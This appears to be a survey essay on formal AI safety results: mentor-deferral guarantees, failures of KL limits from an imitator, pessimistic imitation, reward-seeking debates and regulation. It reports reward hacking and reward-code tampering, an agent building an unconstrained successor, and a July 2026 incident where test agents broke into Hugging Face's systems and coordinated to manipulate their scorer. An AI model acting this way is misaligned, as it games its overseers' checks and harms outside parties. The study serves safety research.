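Ebtekar and Cohen measure novelty by stopping complexity, a concept from earlier work on algorithmic information. The stopping complexity of a history is the length of the shortest program that reads the history from the beginning and halts exactly at its end. If the robot has just opened the valve for the first time, the stopping complexity is low, because the program can be as short as "halt when the valve first opens". A typical moment in a long routine can be identified only by its step number, which takes about 20 bits to specify around the millionth step.

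Low stopping complexity lowers the agent's value. Combining any program that halts at the present moment with a program for the world gives a hypothesis in which rewards become $-L$ forever once the halting program stops. This hypothesis fits all the data so far. If the halting program is short, the hypothesis has enough weight to push the agent's value down to −1 or below.

From this Ebtekar and Cohen derive their safety guarantee. Let $E$ be an event that a program of length $K(E)$ can recognise from the history. If

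$$L \ge 2^{K(E)+C}$$

then the optimiser never triggers $E$ before a mentor does. The constant $C$ depends on the reference machine and covers the code that joins the two programs. The optimiser avoids triggering $E$ because the action that would do so has an expected value of −1 or less. If a mentor triggers $E$, the agent's value falls in the same way and a mentor remains in control for the next step. It can then take precautions, including shutting the agent down.

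Unlike the 2020 theorem, this guarantee holds with certainty and does not weaken as the true world becomes more complex. It also covers repetitions of an event. The optimiser can cause the $n$th occurrence only if

$$n\,(\log_2(n+1))^2 > L\cdot 2^{-K(E)-C}$$

If $K(E)+C = 20$ and $L = 2^{20}$, the optimiser may be able to trigger the event after mentors have done so once. If $L = 2^{30}$ instead, it cannot trigger the event until mentors have done so 37 times.

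The measure also picks out some harmless moments. For example, "Halt at step $2^{40}$" is a short program, so the agent may hand over control at that step even if nothing unusual is happening.

### What the guarantee costs

A large $L$ makes the agent call its mentors more often. Ebtekar and Cohen prove that the expected number of steps at which the value is −1 or less, over the agent's whole life, is at most

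$$\frac{L}{1-\gamma}\,\ln\frac{1}{w}$$

where $w$ is the prior weight of the true environment. The value can fall that low only if the agent gives negative rewards a discounted probability of at least $1/L$. No negative reward ever arrives, so each such prediction counts as an error, and dominance limits the total. Over the agent's life, these probabilities add up to at most $\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\ln\frac{1}{w}$, and dividing by $1/L$ gives the bound.

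Suppose $K(E)+C = 20$, $\gamma = 0.9$ and $w = 2^{-100}$. Then $L$ must be at least $2^{20}$, or 1,048,576, and the bound is

$$1{,}048{,}576 \times 10 \times 69.3 \approx 727 \text{ million}$$

At one action per second, that would be 23 years of mentor time. The true number could be much smaller, and it is finite even for an agent that lives forever. But each extra bit needed to describe the event doubles the bound, and 20 bits is very little for describing a real catastrophe. If $K(E)+C$ were 100, the bound would be $2^{80}$ times as high.

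The guarantee about performance has a similar problem. Let $g_t$ be the amount by which the agent's value at step $t$ falls short of that of its best mentor, or 0 if there is no shortfall. Write $B$ for $L+1$, $H$ for $1/(1-\gamma)$ and $\lambda$ for $\ln(1/w)$. Counting only mentors that the agent selects with probability at least $\epsilon$ when it starts a random episode, Ebtekar and Cohen prove that

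$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T} g_t^2\Big] \le T^{2/3}\Big(\frac{H\ln T}{4} + 6B^2 + \frac{4(B+1)^2\lambda}{\epsilon^2}\Big) + 12H^2B^2\,T^{1/3} + 8H^3B^2L\lambda$$

Every term grows more slowly than $T$, so the average squared shortfall tends to zero. The number of steps with a shortfall of $\epsilon$ or more therefore grows more slowly than $T^{2/3+\epsilon}$. This improves on the 2020 result, which gives no rate and covers only one mentor. However, the bound contains the square of $L$. With the numbers above and a single mentor, it exceeds $T$ until about step $3 \times 10^{43}$, and it gives no information before then because $g_t^2$ is never more than 1.

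Ebtekar and Cohen also acknowledge that the agent is incomputable, and that a version that considers only fast programs would still be very slow. They suggest that neural networks might approximate the design, and they call for experiments to find out how much performance an agent has to give up for safety.

The agent also cannot distinguish good novelty from bad. If an achievement is simple to describe and beyond the mentors' ability, the agent will avoid it just as it avoids a catastrophe. More adventurous mentors would let the agent do more, but somebody would have to establish that they were safe even when taking over partway through another policy's plan, a condition that fails in the coin example.

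The agent might also build a successor without the same constraints, and a mentor who then took control of the original agent might be unable to stop the successor. The guarantee would prevent this only if a sufficiently short program could recognise the relevant step from the history. If the agent assembled the successor gradually, through ordinary-looking actions, there might be no such step.

### Staying close to an imitation of a trusted person

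Calling a mentor takes up a lot of the mentor's time. A common alternative is to train a model that imitates trusted people and then limit how far an agent can depart from it. Companies do this with language models by first training a network to predict human text, then training it further with rewards while penalising its KL divergence from the original network, known as the base policy. *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) shows that this limit can fail when the base policy is a Bayesian imitator.

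If an agent always takes an action to which the base policy gives probability $p$, the KL divergence is $\ln(1/p)$ nats. This is about 6.9 nats for an action with probability 1/1,000 and infinite for an action with probability zero. If the base policy were the trusted person, any finite limit on the divergence would prevent the agent from doing anything that person would never do. Some other measures of distance lack this property. A limit on total variation distance caps how much probability the agent can shift, so moving 1 per cent of its probability to a forbidden action would count the same as moving it to any other action.

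An imitator of the trusted person cannot be certain which actions that person would never take. Suppose the person would never press a certain button, but the imitator gives pressing it a probability of 1 per cent. The person's KL divergence from the imitator is only about 0.01 nats, so the imitation looks excellent. But an agent that matches the imitator, and so presses the button with the same probability, has a KL divergence of zero from the imitator and an infinite one from the person.

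The main theorem shows how an optimiser can exploit this uncertainty after a new event. Let $U$ be the utility function that the agent maximises, and let $\xi$ be a universal Bayesian predictor that has watched the trusted person act. Suppose event $E$ happens for the first time at the end of history $h$. For any value $v$ below the best achievable, some policy $\pi$ has a value above $v$ and satisfies

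$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\xi) \le K(U) + K(E) + K\big(v\,\xi(h)\big) + d \ \text{ bits}$$

where $\xi(h)$ is the probability that the predictor gave to the history and $d$ is a small constant.

The proof uses the same construction as the valve example. For every hypothesis about the trusted person, there is another that matches it until $E$ happens and then runs a program that pursues $U$. If the switch adds 30 bits, the second hypothesis has at least $2^{-30}$ times the weight of the first, and no observation before $E$ can change this ratio. After $E$, the imitator therefore assigns a probability of at least $2^{-30}$ to the person pursuing $U$ from then on. The optimiser can pursue $U$ with certainty while its total KL divergence from the imitator is only about 21 nats, whether it acts for a thousand steps or a million. Here, the uncertainty that makes Golden Handcuffs call a mentor gives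 the optimiser more freedom.

The agent can imitate the base policy without using any of its budget, wait until something simple and new happens, and then use all of it. It does not have to cause the event itself. If $U$ is the sum of rewards, $K(U)$ is small. $K(v\,\xi(h))$ is harder to estimate, but an agent that accepts as little as half the best value can choose $v$ so that $v\,\xi(h)$ is a power of two. For a history with a probability of about $2^{-1{,}000{,}000}$, specifying that power takes roughly 20 to 30 bits.

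More training data barely improves the constraint. Cohen and colleagues point out that the amount of data does not appear in the bound. More data mainly leaves fewer simple events that have never happened, which raises $K(E)$. They prove that the complexity of the simplest new event still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. This is because reaching a given step number is itself a new event, and some enormous numbers have very short descriptions. The proof sets no limit on how long the agent waits, so an agent with a short life might never see such an event. As a practical comparison, they cite self-driving cars, which still meet unprecedented road conditions despite enormous datasets.

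### An experiment with a language model

Cohen and colleagues looked for a similar effect in Mixtral, a language model they described as nearly state of the art. Their agent played a teacher in a written conversation, and the Mixtral base model played the student. After each student reply, the agent received a reward between 0 and 1, based on a separate program's rating of how positive the reply was. Each conversation ended after 256 tokens (words or word fragments).

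The base policy was also the Mixtral base model. Developers usually apply a fixed penalty for each nat of divergence, but the researchers found this penalty hard to tune, so they built a network that could not exceed a total divergence budget for the conversation. They completed three training runs with a budget of 20 nats and four with a budget of 10. They discarded one of the 10-nat agents because it earned much less reward than the others.

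The trained agents often said nothing. The student then tended to say nothing too, which counted as neutral and earned a reward of 0.5. The agents used most of their budget on the first few replies, after which staying silent used little more. With a budget of 20 nats, the agent switched from double to single line spacing to fit more replies into the conversation. With 10 nats, it could not reliably produce silence, but it still used nearly all its budget trying.

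A budget of 10 nats is enough to raise the probability of a pattern from 1 in 22,000 to certainty. The researchers doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations would have a teacher repeatedly say nothing to remarks such as "I didn't want to bother you", so they conclude that the agent is probably further from the human data than from the model of that data. This is an estimate, since they did not count such conversations in Mixtral's training data.

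They also doubled the conversation length to 512 tokens while keeping the total budget the same. This halved the budget per token, but empty replies remained about as common with a total budget of 10 nats and became more common with 20. The researchers therefore advise developers to monitor the total divergence over a conversation instead of the average per token.

Another language model, GPT-3.5-turbo, then compared pairs of transcripts. It usually preferred the one whose teacher had received less reward training:

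| Comparison | Usually judged better | Usually judged more complex or unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
| Base model and 10-nat agent | Base model (84.7%) | Base model (71.0%) |
| Base model and 20-nat agent | Base model (88.7%) | Base model (96.0%) |
| 10-nat agent and 20-nat agent | 10-nat agent (82.3%) | 10-nat agent (85.7%) |

The experiment supports one part of the theory, that an optimiser can amplify a simple behaviour its imitator has not ruled out while diverging little from the imitator. It does not test whether the best way to earn reward is usually simple. Silence was a good way to earn reward here, but it was simple for unrelated reasons. The agents also did not wait for an unprecedented event, and Mixtral is not an explicit Bayesian imitator. The experiment used one model and one task, and the only harm was bad teaching.

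### An imitator that asks for help

Cohen and colleagues propose replacing the ordinary imitator with a pessimistic one. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, had already designed such an imitator. It keeps a set of the most probable models of the person it imitates. A model belongs to the set if its weight is at least a fraction $\alpha$ of the combined weight of itself and all the models ranked above it. For each action, the imitator uses the lowest probability that any model in the set assigns:

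$$\pi^i(a \mid h) = \min_{\pi' \in \Pi^\alpha} \pi'(a \mid h)$$

These minimums can add up to less than 1, and the imitator asks the person to act with the remaining probability. Suppose one model predicts left with probability 0.7 and right with 0.3, and another gives each 0.5. The imitator goes left with probability 0.5, goes right with probability 0.3, and defers to the person with probability 0.2. If any model in the set gives an action zero probability, the imitator never takes that action itself.

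If the person's true policy has prior weight $w$, it stays in the set forever with probability at least $1-\alpha/w$. Cohen and colleagues also prove that requests for help become rarer. If $\theta_t$ is the probability of asking at step $t$ and there are $|\mathcal{A}|$ actions, then

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \theta_t^3\Big] \le |\mathcal{A}|\,\alpha^{-3}\Big(\frac{24}{w}+12\Big)$$

In a small simulation, the imitator performed far better than this bound requires. It learned to choose restaurants for three demanding clients of a travel agency, starting with 531,441 possible models of the employee it was imitating. A client would leave if the recommendations clearly did not match their tastes. Over 20 runs of 32,768 steps each, no client left, and the imitator asked for help an average of 487 times per run, on about 4 per cent of the clients' requests. With the same settings, the right-hand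 side of the bound is about $2 \times 10^{50}$.

Another theorem limits how likely a bad event can become when the imitator replaces the person, given the event's probability under the person. The limit approaches zero as that probability does, but extremely slowly. With two actions, 1,000 steps, $w = 0.01$ and $\alpha = 0.0001$, the limit is below 1 only if the event's probability under the person is less than about $10^{-7{,}000{,}000}$. The theorem is therefore useful mainly for things the person would practically never do.

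Cohen and colleagues sum up the new rule, which limits an agent's KL divergence from the imitator, as "Don't do anything I mightn't do". When the true policy is in the set, the imitator never gives an action a higher probability than the person would, so the agent's divergence from the imitator is at least as large as its divergence from the person. An agent that stays within 10 nats of the imitator is therefore also within 10 nats of the person. It cannot press the button that the person would never press, because giving that action any probability would make the divergence infinite.

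Sometimes no action will fit within the budget, and the agent must then be free to stop and ask for help. The rule may also prevent the agent from using methods that no person would think of. It does not forbid things that the person does only rarely, since a budget of 10 nats still allows the agent to do with certainty what the person would do once in 22,000 times.

The theory requires the true policy to be among the imitator's hypotheses, and $\alpha$ to be well below that policy's prior weight, which the designers do not know. Nobody has yet found a practical way to build a good approximation of the imitator. Cohen and colleagues suggest that a group of separately trained models might be a first step, but they hesitate to recommend it where a catastrophe is possible. Using the lowest probability that any model in the group assigns to a harmful action prevents that action only if at least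 one model has learned that the person would not take it.

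## What carries over to trained agents, and what people want solved first

Companies build their agents by training a neural network to predict human text and then adjusting it with rewards, not by starting from a universal prior. A theorem about AIXI applies to such an agent only if the agent meets the theorem's assumptions, and for most of the theorems nobody has shown that it does.

Genewein and colleagues argue that because AIXI is a learning algorithm, it should be compared to a network's architecture and training method. A trained network should be compared to an AIXI that has already received the same training data. That AIXI would have read a great deal about computers, power cuts and falling anvils, so failures caused by inexperience would be less likely. It would still treat its own actions as inputs and add up the rewards in its percepts.

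### A shared preference for simplicity

Neural networks have no rule that favours short programs, but they behave somewhat as if they did. In *Deep Learning Generalizes Because the Parameter-Function Map Is Biased Towards Simple Functions*, Valle-Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2019) studied small networks that answer yes or no to strings of seven bits. When these networks are given random weights, some very simple sets of answers, such as "yes" to every string, come up again and again. There are 128 such strings, and so $2^{128}$, or about $3 \times 10^{38}$, possible sets of answers. If all of these were equally likely, a billion random networks would almost certainly never produce the same set twice.

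An earlier result by Dingle, Camargo and Louis suggests why. For many processes that turn random inputs into outputs, the probability of an output $f$ obeys a limit of the form

$$P(f) \lesssim 2^{-a\tilde K(f)-b}$$

Here $\tilde K$ is a computable stand-in for Kolmogorov complexity, and the constants $a$ and $b$ depend on the process but not on the output. The universal prior gives $f$ a weight of about $2^{-K(f)}$, which has the same form. But the limit is only an upper bound on an output's probability, so a simple output can also be rare.

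In *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025) used the probabilities of functions under random weights as a prior and applied Bayes' rule to the training data. This accurately predicted which functions the networks learned in ordinary training. The strength of the bias toward simple functions also mattered. There are roughly $2^K$ functions of complexity $K$, so if each has a prior probability of about $2^{-K}$, every level of complexity has the same total weight, and the data can determine which level is favored. If the probability fell only as $2^{-0.9K}$, functions of complexity 100 would have 256 times the total weight of functions of complexity 20, and a network would usually fit its data with a complicated function. When Mingard and colleagues weakened the bias by starting the networks with larger random weights, the networks did worse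 on new examples of simple patterns.

Large language models provide a different kind of evidence. A good predictor can compress data because it needs few bits to record what it expected. Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues found in *Language Modeling Is Compression* (2023) that a model trained mainly on text compressed samples of speech to about 16 per cent of their original size. FLAC, a format designed for audio, managed about 30 per cent. These figures exclude the size of the model, which was far larger than the data. A universal prior would count the model's bits unless the predictor had already learned them from earlier data.

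These experiments don't show that a network has a universal prior. A table of 128 answers is far too small to contain a simulated civilisation, and a network does a limited amount of computation for each prediction. The experiments therefore lend little support to Christiano's argument, which depends on programs being able to run for billions of years without losing weight in the prior.

What counts as simple also depends on the network. A one-line program can check whether a string contains an odd number of ones, but this pattern is hard for ordinary networks to learn. The architecture takes the place of the reference machine, so choosing an architecture raises the same problem as choosing a machine.

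### From a good predictor to an agent

Genewein and colleagues describe training on internet text as a limited approximation of universal compression that improves with scale. On this view, a developer could approach AIXI by adding planning to an increasingly general predictor. They call it an open question how far current agent software does this, and whether training with rewards teaches a network to plan internally. They also note that current models have trouble with continual learning, very long contexts and robust planning.

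They conclude that universal AI theory gives some reason to think current methods could lead to superintelligence, but that the arguments are incomplete. The theory has not been the main source of modern progress. They compare it to thermodynamics, which does not immediately yield a design for a modern engine, and accept that engineers may build a superintelligence before anyone unifies theory and practice.

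For safety, there is a further gap between a small average error and a small error where it matters. Suppose that a dangerous situation comes up once in a billion predictions. The true probability of disaster is 99 per cent, but the network puts it at 1 per cent. Its extra error in that situation is

$$0.99\ln\frac{0.99}{0.01} + 0.01\ln\frac{0.01}{0.99} \approx 4.5 \text{ nats}$$

Averaged over all its predictions, this is only 0.0000000045 nats. A developer looking at the average would not notice it, and training would do almost nothing to correct it. An agent that plans with this network could still seek out that situation, because the network wrongly predicts that it is safe.

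Whether a particular result carries over depends on the condition behind it:

| Result about ideal agents | Condition behind it | Does a trained network meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| A false belief can last forever | The agent sees only the results of its own actions | Yes, while it learns from its own actions; records of other people's actions help |
| Simulated civilisations can influence predictions | Slow programs keep their full weight | Probably not in this form |
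| The agent overlooks damage to its own processor | It never predicts its own actions | Not in general, since a language model's training teaches it to predict text like its own |
| The agent takes control of its reward | It plans to obtain reward | Disputed |
| A limit on divergence from an imitator fails in new situations | The imitator cannot rule out what the person would never do | In part, as the Mixtral experiment suggests |

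### Whether reward becomes the goal

AIXI pursues reward because its formula tells it to. In training, reward has a different function. A basic policy-gradient method, the family of algorithms most often used to train language models with rewards, changes the network's weights $\theta$ after each action by

$$\Delta\theta = \alpha\, R\, \nabla_\theta \ln \pi_\theta(a \mid h)$$

Here $\pi_\theta(a \mid h)$ is the probability that the network takes action $a$ after history $h$, $R$ is the reward that followed, and $\alpha$ sets the size of the change. A high reward makes the same action more likely next time. The formula does not require the network to represent reward or have it as a goal.

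The AI safety researcher Alex Turner bases an objection on this difference in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022). He calls an agent a reward optimizer if it would reliably choose getting reward without completing the task over completing the task without reward. If its task were to eat pizza, for example, such an agent would rather get the reward than the pizza. Turner argues that reward strengthens whatever computation produced the rewarded action, and that this will not by itself create an agent whose main goal is reward.

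The cleaning robot, for example, could hold a photograph of a clean room in front of its camera. Suppose a trained version does this by chance once in a million steps. In 100,000 steps of training, there is about a 90 per cent chance that it never tries the photograph, in which case training never reinforces the trick. Meanwhile, each reward for cleaning makes cleaning more likely. AIXI, by contrast, might try the photograph on purpose.

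Turner limits the claim to policy-gradient methods that do not plan with a model of the world, so it is compatible with the theorems about AIXI. But it challenges the assumption that an agent trained with rewards will reason as AIXI does, which weakens the case that such an agent would take control of its reward.

One reply is that training favours reward-seeking whenever doing the task doesn't get the most reward. Suppose 2 per cent of the training tasks have a faulty grader that rejects the right answer and accepts a wrong one. A network that always does the task gets an average reward of 0.98, while one that works out what the grader accepts gets 1. Training pushes towards the second behaviour, provided the network sometimes shows it to begin with. But training could also push towards a collection of narrow tricks for particular graders rather than a general desire for reward.

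Turner originally thought that an agent's goals would form before it had any concept of reward. Language models learn about rewards, graders and cheating before training with rewards begins, so this training could reinforce thoughts about them from the start. Turner has accepted this point and now considers reward-seeking more likely than he did in 2022. He still predicts that training with rewards will not produce it spontaneously.

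In *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, a survey for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Rogero (2026) defines reward hacking as an unexpected and undesirable strategy that scores highly but is not the intended behaviour. He describes agents that write the expected test results into their code, and others that reason explicitly about fooling the grader. Such behaviour alone does not show why an agent cheats. It might want reward, it might want the task to count as solved, or it might cheat because similar shortcuts worked in training.

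Experiments on tampering are closer to the question. *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (Denison et al., 2024) trained a language model on a series of tasks that it could cheat on, then gave it access to code that appeared to be its own reward function. The model rewrote the code in well under 1 per cent of trials. Turner takes the low rate as support for his view. However, a comparison model without this training never rewrote the code in 100,000 trials, so practice in milder cheating seems to have made tampering slightly more likely.

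### The July 2026 incident

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI, the model behind the activity was a research model trained with reinforcement learning and not intended for public release. Two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI systems, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, studied the agents' recorded reasoning. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report that about 1,200 agents communicated without permission and about 700 joined the attack.

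The test consisted of computer-security tasks with an automatic scorer, and an estimated 30 to 40 per cent of the tasks had no permitted solution. Many agents with impossible tasks looked for a way to pass anyway. Wijk and colleagues examined 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour and found that 97 showed interest in obtaining the scorer's code, information about the scorer or direct access to it. About 60 mainly wanted to understand the scorer, while about 30 mainly wanted solutions or records of other agents' attempts. These figures are rough because AI agents did the classifying and the investigators did not have time to check it closely.

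The incident shows that trained agents can form a detailed picture of the process that scores them, and will make extensive efforts to learn about it and influence it. This supports Cohen, Hutter and Osborne's assumption that an advanced agent will consider how its reward reaches it. The agents also aimed to alter the evidence they expected the scorer to use, which goes beyond finding an unintended solution to a task.

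It does not show that reward was their final goal. Turner's definition requires a choice between completing the task without reward and getting the reward without completing the task. An agent with an impossible task never has the first option. A clearer experiment would give the agents tasks they can solve and make clear to them that the scorer will reject honest solutions and accept a false record. An agent whose final goal was the task would still solve it honestly.

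Some agents also gave up their own chances to help others. They ended their runs early, or risked breaking their own task, to give the group information about the scorer. AIXI would not make this trade, because it could never use the information itself. Suppose an agent has a 20 per cent chance of passing, and giving that up would raise the chances of 100 others by 1 percentage point each. The others would gain 1 expected pass in total, but the agent would lose 0.2, so it would refuse if it wanted only its own reward.

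Even so, this evidence against selfish reward-seeking is weaker than it looks. Some of the agents that volunteered believed the scorer would fail them whatever they did, so they thought they had little to lose. One agent cancelled its experiment just before finishing because it judged the risk to its task too high. A researcher told the investigators that OpenAI had trained the agents to collaborate in certain cases, which may explain some of the cooperation.

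The agents often recognised that the attack was outside their task, but this rarely stopped them. Greenblatt (2026) writes in a separate summary that they rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans. The investigation did not cover how the behaviour arose in training or whether it was part of a wider pattern, so it does not show whether the agents wanted a high score or had a strong learned habit of never giving up.

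Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* warns that a motive such as seeking reward might give way to a more ambitious one during deployment. If one copy of a model adopted a long-term goal, it might pass the goal to other copies through shared memory or further training. An agent's behaviour before release would then be an unreliable guide to its later goals.

### Foundations first

Some researchers think that people need to understand how idealised agents should reason before they can trust a powerful agent. *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2017) sets out a research programme based on this view. The programme includes many of the same problems as Demski and Garrabrant's *Embedded Agency*, and also covers how to build an agent that lets people correct it.

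They argue that a developer may well build a capable system without such a theory, but would find it hard to justify high confidence that the system will keep behaving well once it is more capable than its tests allowed for. Assuming unlimited computing power helps separate the conceptual difficulties from the computational ones. If nobody can say how an agent with unlimited computation should solve a problem, faster computers or better approximations won't supply the answer.

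Computer chess is an encouraging precedent. In 1950 Claude Shannon described how a machine could play chess by searching ahead, 47 years before a computer beat the world champion in a match. But the rules of chess do not depend on what the player is made of, and a chess program does not have to account for the possibility that its own processor is part of the board.

Demski and Garrabrant share the concern. They see their puzzles as signs that current theories of rational agents leave out something basic, and they argue that people need to clear up this confusion to know what they are building. They do not claim that each puzzle would cause a particular disaster. For example, an agent that faces a choice between 5 and 10 dollars will probably not fail because of Löb's theorem.

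The weakness of this position is its lack of an obvious stopping point. Work on the open problems keeps raising new ones, and a developer cannot tell which of them must be solved for a real system. For example, the reflective oracle removed one obstacle to predicting other agents but introduced the assumption that all the agents share the same oracle.

### Formal work as a guide to design

Everitt and Hutter claim less for theory. They offer combinations of the repairs they list as high-level plans for designing an aligned agent. Designers can use these plans without first having a complete theory of agency.

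*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) turned part of this approach into a method. The designer draws a diagram that includes the agent's decision and its utility, with arrows from causes to effects. The agent can have a reason to control an event only if arrows lead from the decision to the event and from the event to the utility. For the cleaning robot, arrows lead from its action to the camera image and on to the reward, so it may have a reason to tamper with the image. For BoMAI, the agent in a sealed room, no path leads from the decision to the outside world and back to the current episode's reward.

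The method depends on knowing what the agent maximises. If Turner is right, a designer can't simply label the training reward as the trained agent's utility. The diagram would show what training might reinforce, but not the trained agent's goals.

Cole Wyeth argues that variants of AIXI deserve their own research programme. He thinks any Bayesian superintelligence must maximise some utility over a rich set of hypotheses, and will therefore resemble AIXI in structure. He also thinks researchers should understand AIXI before they replace it, just as students learn a simple definition of the integral before a more general one. His open problems include how to define utility over the world instead of percepts, which training histories would correct a bad prior, and how AIXI behaves when it is part of its world.

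Wyeth thinks people need not solve the foundational problem of safe self-improvement first, because an aligned superintelligence could work it out by itself. The case for his programme is strongest if future systems plan explicitly with a model of the world, and weaker if they remain collections of learned habits. Even then, AIXI would show what more consistent planning could lead to.

### A ban on capable long-term planners

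In *Regulating advanced artificial agents* (2024), Cohen, Kolt, Bengio, Hadfield and Russell reached a stricter conclusion, that governments should prohibit developers from building sufficiently capable long-term planning agents. These are systems designed to choose plans according to how well the plans serve a goal over a long period. They also propose that governments control the resources needed to build such agents.

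The proposal rests partly on the argument that an advanced agent would take control of its reward, and partly on a problem with testing. If an agent would seize control given the chance, a test that offers a real chance is as dangerous as deployment, and the agent may recognise a false one and behave well. Cohen and Kolt's group therefore does not expect testing to establish that such an agent is safe.

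The July incident supports the first half of this argument, since a test harmed a company that had nothing to do with it. It supports the second half less, because although the agents tried hard to mislead the scorer, their recorded reasoning clearly showed their misconduct, and outsiders could study it afterwards. A more capable agent might not leave such a clear record.

A ban would have to define which trained systems count as long-term planners, and a network's planning horizon is not directly visible. Regulators could look at how a developer trained the network, for example whether one reward covered a week of actions or a single reply. That test is easier to apply, but it might miss a network that learned to plan further ahead than its training required. A ban on long-term planners would still allow agents with a short horizon, such as BoMAI, and systems that imitate trusted people.

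### Learning from current systems

Other researchers expect most progress on alignment to come from experiments on real systems. Jan Leike, whose proofs undermined several claims about AIXI's optimality, took this position when he led alignment research at OpenAI. In *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022), he argued that people need to align one system that is good enough to help with the research, and then use it to align the next, rather than solve alignment for every future system themselves.

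Leike's main reason is that judging work is usually easier than producing it. People could check an AI system's proposals even if they could not have thought of them, and could use other AI systems to help. Experiments on current models also give quick feedback, whereas a theory of ideal agents may focus on problems that trained systems never have.

The investigation of the July incident was a small trial of this kind of assisted checking. Wijk and colleagues had about 1,300 agent records, many of them millions of words or word fragments long. They could not have read them all, so they spent roughly $400,000 in computing credits on AI agents to analyse them. The agents made the work much faster, but they also made errors that the investigators missed for some time. The model behind the agents had also taken part in the incident, and the investigators could not rule out that it misled them.

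The empirical approach works best when failures are visible and people survive them. The theorems about traps concern mistakes that leave an agent unable to continue, and so unable to learn from them. A research community has the same problem if its first serious failure is irreversible.

### Safety cases before training continues

In September 2026, OpenAI called for safety cases before frontier training runs continue. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated purpose. It puts the burden of proof on the developer, whereas usually critics have to show that a system is dangerous.

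The July incident suggests why such a condition should apply before deployment. The main model involved was a research model that OpenAI had no plans to release, so a rule for released products only would not have covered it. A developer would need to argue that training and testing are safe, including what happens if the agents get out of the test environment or start to cooperate.

Formal results could supply parts of the argument if the developer also gives evidence that the results' assumptions hold. Suppose a developer claims that an agent has no reason to gain power outside its sealed room because it values only the current episode's reward. The claim follows for an ideal agent with that goal. For a trained network, the developer would also have to show that the network has that goal, and a reward that stops at the end of each episode does not prove that it does.
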